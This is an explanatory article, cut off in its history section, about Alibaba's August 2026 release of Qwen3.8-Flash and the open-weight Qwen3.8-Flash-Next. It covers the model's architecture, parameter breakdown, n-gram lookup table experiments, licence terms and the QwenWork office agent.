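# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the preview of the Qwen4 architecture

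## What did Alibaba release in August 2026?

On 26 August 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model for its paid services, and released a closely related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for anyone to download. Qwen is the name of both Alibaba's family of AI models and the team that builds them. Both models take text, images and video and produce text. Flash-Next is an experimental model that Qwen released to show the architecture (the internal layout of the network) it planned to use for its next generation, Qwen4.

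The model has 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion in a separate lookup table, and it activates about 6 billion parameters for each token. A parameter (or weight) is one of the numbers that a model learns in training. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Language models read and write text in tokens, and providers bill by the token.

Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Flash and the free download of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a single evening, Beijing time. Yicai's *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026) reported at 20:42 that Qwen3.8-Flash would go live that night in QwenWork, Alibaba's AI service for office tasks, and would soon be open to outside developers. iFeng's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) reported the launch and the download together at 21:03. TechNode gave the download time as 11 p.m. and also listed a second version in FP8, a format that stores each parameter in eight bits instead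 of the usual sixteen. Willison's weblog entry *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), dated the same day, describes trying compressed copies on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from NVIDIA.

Some of that evening's coverage mixed up the two names. iFeng wrote that Alibaba had open-sourced Qwen3.8-Flash, but the files are named Flash-Next. Qwen's model card, the documentation published with the files, describes Qwen3.8-Flash as the official version, based on Flash-Next with added production features.

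### How a model of this kind works

A language model writes one token at a time. It splits the input into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. Flash-Next has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, and each vector is a list of 2,560 numbers. A separate vision encoder turns images and video frames into vectors that the same network can process. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in Flash-Next. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

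Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back in, so the vector becomes a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far, called the residual stream. This makes deep networks trainable, but *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team's (2026) technical report on the model, explains that whatever an early layer adds must compete with everything that later layers add. Flash-Next widens the stream to four parallel branches and puts a learned gate in front of each layer's input. Qwen calls this the Gated Residual.

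Each layer has two parts. One part moves information between tokens, and the standard method is attention. For each token, an attention layer compares the token's query vector with the key vector of every earlier token, then blends the earlier tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to better matches. This lets a model connect a pronoun on page 90 with a name on page 2. But long inputs take a lot of computation and memory. Because each token is compared with every earlier one, an input 64 times as long requires roughly 4,096 times as many comparisons. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

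Much of Flash-Next's design is an attempt to reduce the computing resources that this kind of attention needs. Thirty-six of its 48 layers replace it with Gated DeltaNet, which summarises all the earlier text in a fixed-size memory. The other twelve use Qwen Sparse Attention, which scores the earlier text in blocks of four tokens and attends only to the highest-scoring blocks.

The other part of each layer processes every token separately and contains most of the parameters. Flash-Next divides this part into many small networks, called experts, in a design known as mixture of experts. Each layer has 512 of them. A small scoring network, the router, picks ten for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters at a time. This reduces only computation, because the next token may need different experts and all of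 them must stay available. Willison called the model "pretty big" but said the low number of active parameters makes it considerably faster.

The extra 51 billion parameters work differently again. They form a large table of vectors, the n-gram embedding, which the model consults at its second layer, using the last two or three tokens as the key. A lookup costs almost no arithmetic, and the table can stay in a computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarcer memory on the accelerator, the chip that does the heavy computation. (TNW's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) describes the keys as fragments of two or three characters. They are runs of two or three tokens, which is usually a good deal more text.)

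A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the user's input and its own output. Flash-Next has a native window of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to a million with YaRN, a method that rescales the signals marking each token's position.

Qwen published figures for both stages of training, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has had little practice at following requests. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The technical report compares base models with one another, and its statement that Flash-Next took about a ninth of its predecessor's training computation refers to pre-training. The coding and office-work scores in the model card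 are for the post-trained model, which by default writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Flash-Next has open weights, which means Alibaba has published the finished model's parameters as files. Anyone with a computer that has enough memory can run the model, inspect it or train it further, within the terms of Qwen's own licence. Developers can also use the model through an API (application programming interface), where their programs send requests over the internet to Alibaba's servers and they pay by the token.

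### From Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8

Alibaba had done this once before, in September 2025, when it released Qwen3-Next. GMT8 Press' *Qwen3-Next* (2025) dates the release to the 12th. Like other names in the family, the model's full name, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gives its total parameters (80 billion) and the number activated for each token (3 billion). Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the team's own account of the model, reports as its main finding that a network with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer beat networks built from only one of the two kinds. The team also raised the number of experts per layer from 128 to 512. It led with a compute comparison, much as it would eleven months later, reporting that the base model matched or slightly beat the older Qwen3-32B with 9.3% of the computation.

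The post ended with a plan to refine the architecture into Qwen3.5, which Qwen did. Labonne's *Qwen3.5* describes a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, that alternates between the same two kinds of layer. Qwen used this design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a post by LMSYS, the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. LMSYS adds that Flash-Next has the same role for Qwen4 that Qwen3-Next had for Qwen3.5.

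The "3.8" in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a little misleading because it refers to the product generation, not the model's architecture. The tags on the download pages are a better guide to the architecture. Qwen tagged the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model of the same generation, as "qwen3_5_moe_text", but tagged those of Flash-Next as "qwen4_exp".

Three other Qwen models come up again and again in comparisons with Flash-Next.

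| Model | Total parameters | Activated per token | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 3 billion | preview of Qwen3.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 397 billion | 17 billion | Qwen3.5 line |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | Qwen3.5 line |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Qwen3.5 line |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in the n-gram table | 6 billion | preview of Qwen4 |

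Most of Qwen's efficiency claims use Qwen3.7-Plus as the baseline. The stated design goal of Flash-Next was to keep the quality of this much larger model with a fraction of the computation. Qwen3.7-Plus is easy to confuse with the Qwen3.5 model that Labonne describes, because the two have the same dimensions and the technical report often calls Qwen3.7-Plus only the "397B-A17B" predecessor. The report does use the name Qwen3.7-Plus in its results.

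Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, meaning it has no separate experts and uses every parameter to process every token. It is less than a quarter the size of Flash-Next and needs far less memory, but it does more computation per token because it activates more than four times as many parameters.

Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship that summer, on 2 August and published its weights later in the month, along with those of Qwen3.8-27B. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, this was the first time Alibaba had let anyone download a model from its top tier, although the downloadable version handles only text. Flash-Next followed at the end of the month. It uses the least computation per token of the three models and is the only one with a new design.

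"Flash" is Alibaba's label for quick, inexpensive models. An earlier Flash model, which Alibaba Cloud sold as qwen3.6-flash, had 35 billion parameters and activated 3 billion. The new one is considerably larger.

Flash-Next keeps much of Qwen3-Next's design: three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, 512 experts, and ten routed experts plus one shared expert for each token. The new parts are the sparse attention in every fourth layer, the four-branch residual stream, the n-gram table and the revised training recipe. Judging by Qwen3-Next, outsiders can learn a lot from a Qwen preview about the models that follow, because Qwen went on to use what worked in that 80-billion-parameter model in one thirty times its size.

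### Why publish the architecture first?

Qwen's stated reason is practical. TechNode reported that the team wanted to give developers a chance to prepare for the full Qwen4 family.

Supporting a new architecture takes preparation, because a program that runs language models needs new code for every new kind of layer. When Qwen3-Next launched, existing releases of Transformers, the standard open-source library for such models, lacked that code. People who tried to load the model with them got an error message, and Alibaba Cloud told them to install the unreleased development version instead. Even then, the library did not generally support multi-token prediction, one of the model's main features, which speeds up writing by drafting several tokens ahead.

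The SGLang developers worked with Qwen, NVIDIA and the chipmaker AMD to have support for Flash-Next ready on release day. Some of their code is specific to this architecture. For instance, the four-branch residual stream requires an extra step before each part of a layer to merge the branches into a single vector. On one of NVIDIA's recent chips, new code cut the time for that step from 12.36 to 6.03 microseconds when processing four tokens at once. The saving matters because a model repeats the step many thousands of times when writing a long answer. SGLang will already have this code for Qwen4 if Qwen4 keeps the four branches.

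In the model card, Qwen calls Flash-Next an "experimental preview" and invites feedback "as we build what comes next". Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* reproduces the card alongside compressed copies of the model. NVIDIA also described Flash-Next as a release for developers to experiment with and evaluate. Qwen does not promise in the card or the technical report that Qwen4 will keep every component, and the plan for Qwen3.5 had also been to refine the design of its preview.

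Qwen also argues in the card that progress now depends on both how far and how efficiently developers can scale their models, and that tasks that take a model many steps increasingly dominate real use. Such tasks build up very long contexts, where ordinary attention requires the most computing resources.

The model card recommends the n-gram table for accelerators with little memory. TNW connected this with American export controls, which keep the best chips from Chinese laboratories. Qwen did not give this reason, so it is TNW's inference, though it may well have been part of the motive. The design makes sense without it, because memory is expensive for everyone who runs large models. Willison, who faced no export controls, was also short of memory on his desktop machine, and the copies he tried had been compressed to between 72 and 79 gigabytes.

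## How do Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next differ?

Qwen3.8-Flash runs on Alibaba's servers as a paid service. Users of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next run the model on their own or rented computers, under a licence that restricts what some businesses may do with it.

According to the model card, Qwen added production features to Flash, including a default context window of one million tokens and built-in tools. Alibaba Cloud, which sells access to Flash, gives more detail on its page for the model.

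| | Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Alibaba's API and QwenWork | free download |
| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens | 262,144 tokens, extendable to 1,000,000 |
| Input | text, images, video | text, images, video |
| Web search | built in, in two of six regions | users connect their own |
| Further training by customers | not available | allowed |
| Parameters | no exact count from Alibaba | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in the n-gram table |

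Users can narrow the gap in context length by changing a setting to extend Flash-Next's window, but Qwen warns that this may make the model worse on shorter texts. Many users will need the longer window. For agentic tasks, in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps, Qwen recommends leaving room for 262,144 tokens of reasoning and another 131,072 for the answer. The total of 393,216 tokens is 1.5 times the native window, before counting any input. Alibaba Cloud limits Flash to the same amounts of reasoning and answer tokens, and accepts up to 983,616 tokens of input when the model reasons before answering.

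A built-in tool is one that the provider operates. When Flash searches the web, Alibaba's servers carry out the search and pass the results to the model. Flash-Next can also use tools, but it only writes the request, and the user's own software has to carry it out and return the result. Web search is the only built-in tool that Alibaba Cloud lists for Flash, and it is available only in the Beijing and Singapore regions. Customers in the Frankfurt, Tokyo, Virginia and Hong Kong regions have to connect a search service themselves, as they would with Flash-Next.

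Alibaba Cloud does not offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) for Flash in any region, so a company that wants a version trained on its own documents has to start from Flash-Next's downloadable weights.

Qwen withheld more from the open version of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, than from Flash-Next. The open version of Max is limited to text and always reasons before it answers. According to Qwen, only the paid version lets users turn the reasoning off. Flash-Next users can turn it off in the downloaded model.

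### When did the API open?

The API was not ready when Alibaba announced the model on 26 August. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* reports that Qwen acknowledged this in its release post, although Qwen had already listed prices. This is consistent with Yicai, which reported that evening that outside developers would get access soon. The API may have opened later that night or on a later day. Alibaba Cloud's page for Flash gives no launch date.

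Developers can now call Flash in all six regions. Alibaba Cloud made it compatible with the API formats of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it works in their coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. In Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong, each customer is limited to 30,000 requests and five million tokens a minute, so a customer who fills the context window each time would reach the token limit after about five requests. Batch inference, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing, is available only in Beijing.

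### Are the weights the same?

Nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether Flash runs on exactly the weights that Qwen published as Flash-Next. Qwen's phrase "based on" could mean the same weights with a longer context window and a search tool, or a model that Qwen trained further.

There is some evidence that the two models are the same size. Novita, another company that sells access to AI models, lists a "Qwen3.8 Flash" with the parameter counts of Flash-Next and the one-million-token window of Flash. But Novita also describes it as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture, which is how Qwen describes Flash-Next, so the listing may combine facts about both models.

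Alibaba used the names loosely too. In its statement about QwenWork, which iFeng reported the day after the launch, it said "Qwen3.8-Flash" had the new architecture and outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. But the model card's detailed comparison with Opus 4.6 is for Flash-Next. Flash-Next's scores are probably a reasonable guide to Flash, but they were not measured on the paid service.

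Running the same prompts through both models would not settle the matter, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and differences could also come from the serving software, the number format or the context setting. One practical advantage of Flash-Next is that a user who keeps a copy of its files knows the model will stay the same, whereas Alibaba can change what it serves as Flash.

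### Who may use the weights commercially?

Most companies may use Flash-Next commercially for free. The Qwen Community License 1.0 lets anyone use, modify, host, fine-tune and sell the model, as long as every copy includes the copyright and permission notices. Qwen provides the model without a warranty.

If a company uses Flash-Next in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, it must also display the model's name prominently in the product's interface.

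The more serious restriction is on companies that compete with Alibaba. Any company that runs a "Model as a Service" or "AI Work Assistant" business needs a separate licence from Qwen before using the model for any commercial purpose. There is no minimum size, so even a two-person startup that sells a coding assistant needs one. The licence gives no price for this permission and no criteria for granting it.

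Under Qwen's definitions, a company offers Model as a Service if it gives outsiders access to a language model and meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data, as an ordinary API does. Passing requests on to a model that someone else hosts does not count. An AI Work Assistant is an independent product designed mainly for coding or office work with AI. The definition excludes single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for other fields such as shopping, and assistants that are one feature of a product with a different main purpose. A hotel-booking site could therefore add a Flash-Next chatbot without asking Qwen, but a startup selling a Flash-Next agent that makes spreadsheets and slides would have to ask first.

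The rule depends on a company's business, regardless of how it plans to use Flash-Next, and also covers the company's affiliates. Read literally, it would require a retailer whose sister company sells a coding assistant to get Qwen's permission before putting Flash-Next in a shopping app. Internal use is exempt, but only if no third party gets access to the model, its capabilities or its outputs. A cloud provider's staff could presumably use Flash-Next to summarise their own meetings, but it is less clear that they could use it to draft a report for a client, since the report could count as an output.

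The two other models that Qwen opened in August have looser terms. Qwen3.8-27B uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no conditions about a company's revenue or line of business. Developers may use, modify and redistribute the model commercially, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026).

Qwen3.8-Max has a custom licence that resembles the one for Flash-Next. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the same thresholds for crediting the model. Both licences require hosting companies and work assistants to get a separate licence, but eWeek reports that for Max this applies only if their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, a threshold that Flash-Next doesn't have. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) called this threshold a safe harbour for smaller startups.

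| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max License | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| Duty to credit the model in the product | none | above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| Separate licence for hosting companies and work assistants | not needed | needed above $50 million in revenue over 12 months | needed at any size |

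Flash-Next has stricter licence terms than the flagship, which is odd for a small experimental model. The licence does not include a reason. One plausible explanation is that many small companies could afford to host Flash-Next and undercut Alibaba's API, whereas few could afford to host the flagship, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

The restrictions may also matter in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties. TNW noted that, under the Act's recitals, the exemption should not cover components that a company charges for or otherwise monetises, but left open whether Flash-Next qualifies for it. Alibaba gives the model to most users for free but reserves the right to charge some businesses, so regulators would have to decide whether that counts as monetising it.

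### What is QwenWork?

The licence's two examples of an AI Work Assistant, Qoder and QwenWork, are both Alibaba products. QwenWork (千问办公 in Chinese) was the first product to use Flash.

QwenWork is an agent for office work. The user describes a job, and the software plans the steps and carries them out. Alibaba (2026) announced on 3 August that QwenWork can build working web applications with their own databases and generate images, video and audio. Alibaba also planned to put it inside DingTalk, its workplace messaging service, where it would write documents, summarise group chats, schedule events and send emails. Users can save a successful procedure as a reusable "skill". iFeng's *阿里“千问办公”开启公测* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who finishes a due diligence report and shares the method with the whole team.

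QwenWork opened as a public test in China for individuals and companies. People can use it on the web or install a desktop program with direct access to their computer. Alibaba said a mobile app and an international edition would follow.

QwenWork users pay for a subscription and spend credits on tasks. Alibaba's announcement gives no price for either. According to iFeng, new users received 2,000 credits when they registered, but the value of those credits is unclear without knowing how many a typical task uses. The Qwen app, Alibaba's consumer chatbot, has its own office assistant, which appears to be separate from QwenWork. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app introduces paid office assistant plans* (2026) lists monthly plans for that assistant at 19, 49 and 128 yuan.

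### What does Standard mode add?

QwenWork started with four model tiers: Economy, Basic, Advanced and Flagship. On the evening of 26 August it added a Standard mode that runs on Flash and is open to all users. From then on, it planned to offer models in two modes, Standard and Advanced, according to Zhitong Finance's *Qianwen Office launched Qwen3.8-Flash for the first time* (2026).

Alibaba said that Standard mode could handle 95% of everyday tasks and that users would need Advanced mode only for the rest. The reports of its statement don't define an everyday task or explain how the company arrived at the 95% figure.

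The model in QwenWork's Standard mode is a version of Flash for office work. The Qwen and QwenWork teams trained it further to plan jobs with many steps, choose tools and compress its context by shortening the record of earlier work so that the important parts still fit. They also adapted the harness, the software around the model that supplies it with files and runs its tools. Flash called through the API and the downloadable Flash-Next may therefore not behave exactly as the model does in QwenWork.

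TechNode's *Alibaba’s QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026) reports Alibaba's test results of about 100% faster generation on a single task and 75% fewer tokens on average. Neither figure has a stated baseline. Both also combine the effects of the new model, extra training, faster serving and new harness, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the architecture.

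By mid-September, the menu offered individual models as well as the two modes. *千问说95%的办公任务标准模式就够了，实测结果有点微妙*, a hands-on review from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, found "Standard | Qwen3.8-Flash" selected by default and marked as recommended. Advanced mode came below it, followed by individual models, including Qwen3.8-Max. Neither the review nor the reports of Alibaba's launch statement identify the model behind Advanced mode.

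The reviewer asked both modes to turn nine stockbrokers' reports about Alibaba into a Word document, then condense that document into a single slide. Two of the files were the same report under different names. Both modes detected the duplicate and used the eight distinct reports.

Standard mode finished the document in 10 minutes and 24 seconds. It grouped the material by subject, gave the range of the brokers' profit forecasts (91.8 billion to 128.4 billion yuan), and warned that the brokers had not all calculated profit the same way. But it explained little about why the forecasts differed. Advanced mode traced the gap mainly to different assumptions about Alibaba's cloud profit margins and its spending on its AI laboratory. It also listed the reports with their dates and ratings.

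The slides differed in a similar way. Standard mode took 3 minutes and 17 seconds and produced a usable slide, but much of the text was too small to read in a meeting room. Advanced mode took 10 minutes and 18 seconds, partly because it checked its own layout. It found and corrected a title that overlapped another box and orange text that was hard to read on white.

The reviewer judged Standard mode's work usable but in need of some editing. One job, run once in each mode, cannot confirm or refute the 95% figure, but it suggests that the figure depends heavily on whether a task counts as done when the user still has to fix the slide.

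## Where do the model's parameters sit, and how many does each token use?

The published Flash-Next model has about 180 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them to process each token. Most of the parameters are in the experts and the n-gram table. The experts hold 121 billion, of which the model uses 2.6 billion per token. The n-gram table holds 51 billion, of which the model reads 2,560 per token.

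### How does the model choose its experts?

The model chooses experts once in every layer, after that layer has moved information between tokens. The token arrives at the router as a vector of 2,560 numbers. The router multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights to get 512 scores, one for each expert. The layer then runs the ten experts with the highest scores and skips the other 502. It also runs the shared expert, whatever the scores are. Finally, it multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight based on that expert's score and adds everything together:

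output = shared expert(x) + w₁ · expert₁(x) + … + w₁₀ · expert₁₀(x)

Here x is the token's vector and w₁ to w₁₀ are the weights. Qwen3-Next rescales the ten weights so that they add up to one, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Flash-Next has the same number of experts and probably does this too.

The next layer has its own router and its own 512 experts, so it makes a new selection. For each token, the model selects experts 48 times, each time picking one of about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of ten.

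The router and the experts learn together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts, despite their name. Each routed expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. The shared expert processes every token, so it can learn what is useful for all of them, and the 512 routed experts don't each have to learn it.

Each expert has three matrices. Two of them each turn the 2,560 numbers into a list of 640. The expert applies a smooth function to each number in one list, multiplies each result by the matching number in the other list, and uses the third matrix to turn the 640 products back into 2,560 numbers. An expert therefore has 3 × 2,560 × 640 = 4,915,200 parameters.

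The model has 512 routed experts in each of its 48 layers. These 24,576 experts hold 120.8 billion parameters. For each token, the model runs eleven experts per layer, or 528 in total, which hold 2.6 billion parameters.

The 2.6 billion figure is based on the assumption that the shared expert is as wide as the others. The model card gives a width of 640 but doesn't specify whether this includes the shared expert. Hugging Face's documentation shows that both kinds have the same width in Qwen3-Next. Doubling the shared expert's width would add only 0.24 billion parameters.

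The remaining 3.4 billion parameters are in parts of the network that run in full for every token. Qwen gives no breakdown, but the dimensions in the model card can be used to calculate one.

| Part of the main model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 120.8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| 36 Gated DeltaNet layers | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
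| 12 Qwen Sparse Attention layers | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Gated Residual | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Total | 124.4 billion | 6.0 billion |

The estimate for the Gated Residual agrees with the figure that lesj0610, in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*, gives for the published files. (lesj0610 is a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face who released a compressed copy of the model.)

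The table leaves out the vocabulary vectors. The model stores one set for reading tokens and another for scoring possible next tokens, each with 248,320 × 2,560 = 0.64 billion parameters. Adding both brings the stored total to within a billion of Qwen's 125 billion. The model uses the scoring set each time it writes a token. Including that set would raise the active total to 6.6 billion, so Qwen probably leaves it out of its figure of 6 billion.

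Experts make up about 97% of the main model's parameters but only 43% of those it uses for each token. Each Gated DeltaNet layer uses about 58 million parameters, slightly more than the 54 million in the eleven experts that run after it. Running five routed experts per layer instead of ten would therefore only reduce the parameters used per token from 6.0 billion to 4.8 billion.

Flash-Next still uses far fewer parameters per token than a dense model such as Qwen3.8-27B. A Hugging Face user who compared the two models' configuration files got the same totals for Flash-Next's experts, with 121 billion parameters stored and 2.6 billion used per token. By that user's dimensions, the 27B model has feed-forward networks instead of experts in its 64 layers, with about 17 billion parameters in total, and each token uses all of them.

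### How does the n-gram table work?

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Many short n-grams, such as "hot dog" and the names of people and places, have a meaning that their parts do not reveal. An ordinary language model has to work out each time that such tokens belong together. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, argues that this wastes several early layers on rebuilding something the model could look up. Qwen took important parts of its design from the paper's lookup module, Engram.

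Flash-Next uses hashing to assign n-grams to table rows, because a table with a separate row for every possible n-gram would be too large. A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples. The hash function is a fixed formula that turns the ID numbers of two or three tokens into a row number. It needs no list of known phrases and produces a row number for any combination, including one that has never occurred before.

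However, unrelated n-grams sometimes get the same row. According to LMSYS, Flash-Next reduces the effect of this by applying eight formulas to the last two tokens and another eight to the last three, counting the current token in both cases. This gives 16 row numbers, and the model joins those rows, each with 160 values, end to end into a vector of 2,560. If two pairs of tokens share a row under one formula, they will almost certainly have different rows under the other seven, so their combined vectors will still differ.

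The model card lists 20 million n-gram embeddings, which at 2,560 values each makes 51.2 billion parameters. lesj0610 found that the table in the files has 320,001,536 rows of 160 values, which gives about the same total. The two descriptions are consistent if each of the 16 formulas has about 20 million rows of its own.

The model always retrieves the same rows for the same n-gram, even when the context calls for something else. The rows for "hot dog" suit a menu but are misleading in a sentence about a panting labrador. Flash-Next therefore compares the retrieved vector with the token's current state before using it. In the formula of Cheng and colleagues, the gate is

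α = sigmoid(h · k / √d)

where h is the token's current vector, k is a key computed from the retrieved rows (both rescaled to a standard size), and d is the length of the vectors. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If h and k match well, α is close to 1 and most of the retrieved information gets through. If they conflict, α is close to 0 and the model largely ignores it. The same mechanism limits the harm when two n-grams share a row.

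Flash-Next computes four of these gates for each token, one per branch of its residual stream. It also runs a short convolution that mixes in gated values from the previous nine positions, and adds the result to the branches at the start of layer 2. Layer 1 has already moved some information between tokens, so the gate can depend on at least a little context.

### Why can the table stay in ordinary memory?

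The row numbers of the n-gram table depend only on the token IDs, so the computer can work out which rows to fetch before the network uses them. For a prompt, all the IDs are available at the start. When the model is writing, the computer can calculate the next row numbers as soon as the model has picked a token. It can then fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the accelerator runs layer 1. Experts can't be chosen this early, because a router can't score them until the token's vector reaches its layer. The experts for layer 30, for example, remain unknown until layer 29 has finished.

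The amount of data is also tiny. The 16 rows for a token take up about 5 kilobytes at two bytes per value. The experts the model runs for that token take up about 5.2 gigabytes, about a million times as much. The connection between ordinary memory and the accelerator is slow compared with the accelerator's own memory, but it can easily carry 5 kilobytes per token.

Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters, about twice the size of Qwen's, in ordinary memory, which reduced speed by less than 3%. They also point out that a small share of n-grams accounts for most lookups, so an operator could keep the common rows in fast memory and the rare ones on a solid-state drive. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes putting such tables in a shared pool of memory, connected through a standard called CXL.

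SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, can both keep Flash-Next's table outside the accelerator. The table takes up 102.4 gigabytes at full precision, so the computer still needs a lot of ordinary memory to hold it.

### Where should the table go, and how big should it be?

Qwen tested the table in three sets of experiments with smaller models. It measured both benchmark scores and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

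In one set of experiments, Qwen put the table at different positions in the network and kept its number of parameters the same. Without a table, the model had a loss of 1.585 and averaged 45.4 points across nine benchmarks. With a table, the loss fell to between 1.540 and 1.544 at every position. The average rose to 47.9 with the table at layer 2, 46.8 at layer 3, 46.6 at layer 10 and 47.4 at layer 25.

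Layer 2 had the highest average, but much of the difference between layers is probably noise, since the averages for layers 2 and 3 differ by more than a point even though the layers are adjacent and have nearly the same loss. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* finds no consistently best depth and justifies choosing layer 2 on the grounds that the computer can fetch the rows during layer 1. If the table were at layer 1, there would be no earlier layer to run during the fetch.

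Splitting the table between two layers did not help either. Layers 2 and 25 together gave the lowest loss, 1.540, but their average of 47.8 was no better than that of layer 2 alone, so the report concludes that one table is enough.

In the position experiment, adding a table improved the model but also made it larger, so the result doesn't show whether a table is a better use of parameters than more experts. Qwen tested that separately by removing experts to make room for the table, keeping the total number of parameters constant.

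| Share of parameters in the table | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.202 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 58.1 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 58.0 |

(The averages are simple means of the scores that Qwen reports. This experiment used a different set of benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with the averages above.)

Loss was lowest with a quarter of the parameters in the table, but the benchmark results don't support moving that many. The model with the lowest loss scored slightly worse on average than the model with no table, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Loss on text from outside the training data also barely changed.

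Cheng and colleagues had run a similar experiment and were far more positive about the table. Their loss was also lowest with 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table. They then compared two 27-billion-parameter models, one with a table and one without, that needed the same amount of computation. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 5.0 higher on the reasoning test BBH and 2.4 higher on the mathematics test MATH. It also scored 97.0 against 84.2 at finding facts hidden in long texts. They attribute this to the lookups handling local patterns, which frees the attention layers to deal with distant text.

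The two teams used different models and training recipes, and nobody has yet worked out which difference matters. Qwen's own results suggest that the table is a way to save money. A parameter in the table seems at best about as useful as one in an expert, but it can be stored in cheaper memory and needs almost no arithmetic.

Qwen still had to determine how large a table to add if the experts stayed the same. It expressed each table's size as a multiple of its tokenizer's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so a 20× table has about 5 million entries.

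| Table size | Loss | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.585 | 62.8 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 68.1 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 64.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 64.7 | 37.3 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 64.7 | 37.0 | 63.1 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 64.9 | 35.3 | 63.0 | 74.9 | 73.2 |

Loss falls each time the table grows, and the last doubling lowers it as much as the one before. Cheng and colleagues found the same steady decline with tables of up to 10 million slots. Most of Qwen's benchmark scores, however, jump when the model gets its first table and then level off, and the two mathematics scores (MATH and GSM8K) slip back as the table grows.

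C-Eval and CMMLU, which test knowledge in Chinese, are the exceptions. Scores on both rise at every step, although CMMLU gains only one point between 20× and 200×. Qwen does not explain why Chinese differs. Chinese exam questions may depend more on names and set phrases that fit into two or three tokens, but MMLU also contains many names and facts, and its score hardly changes after 50×.

The published model's table has 20 million entries. If Qwen counts entries as it did in the experiment, the table is about 80×, between the 50× and 100× tables tested there. Most of the benchmark gains appear by that size, and doubling the table would have used another 100 gigabytes of memory with little benefit outside Chinese.

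Qwen also tried three ways to make better use of each row, but none brought a consistent improvement. The first, copied from Engram, treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token before hashing. The second divides the rows unequally between pairs and triples, and the third reserves rows according to how often n-grams occur.

### Where did the idea come from?

N-grams are much older than today's language models. Earlier systems predicted the next word by counting which words had followed the same short sequence in a large collection of text. They handled common phrases well but could not use anything before the last few words.

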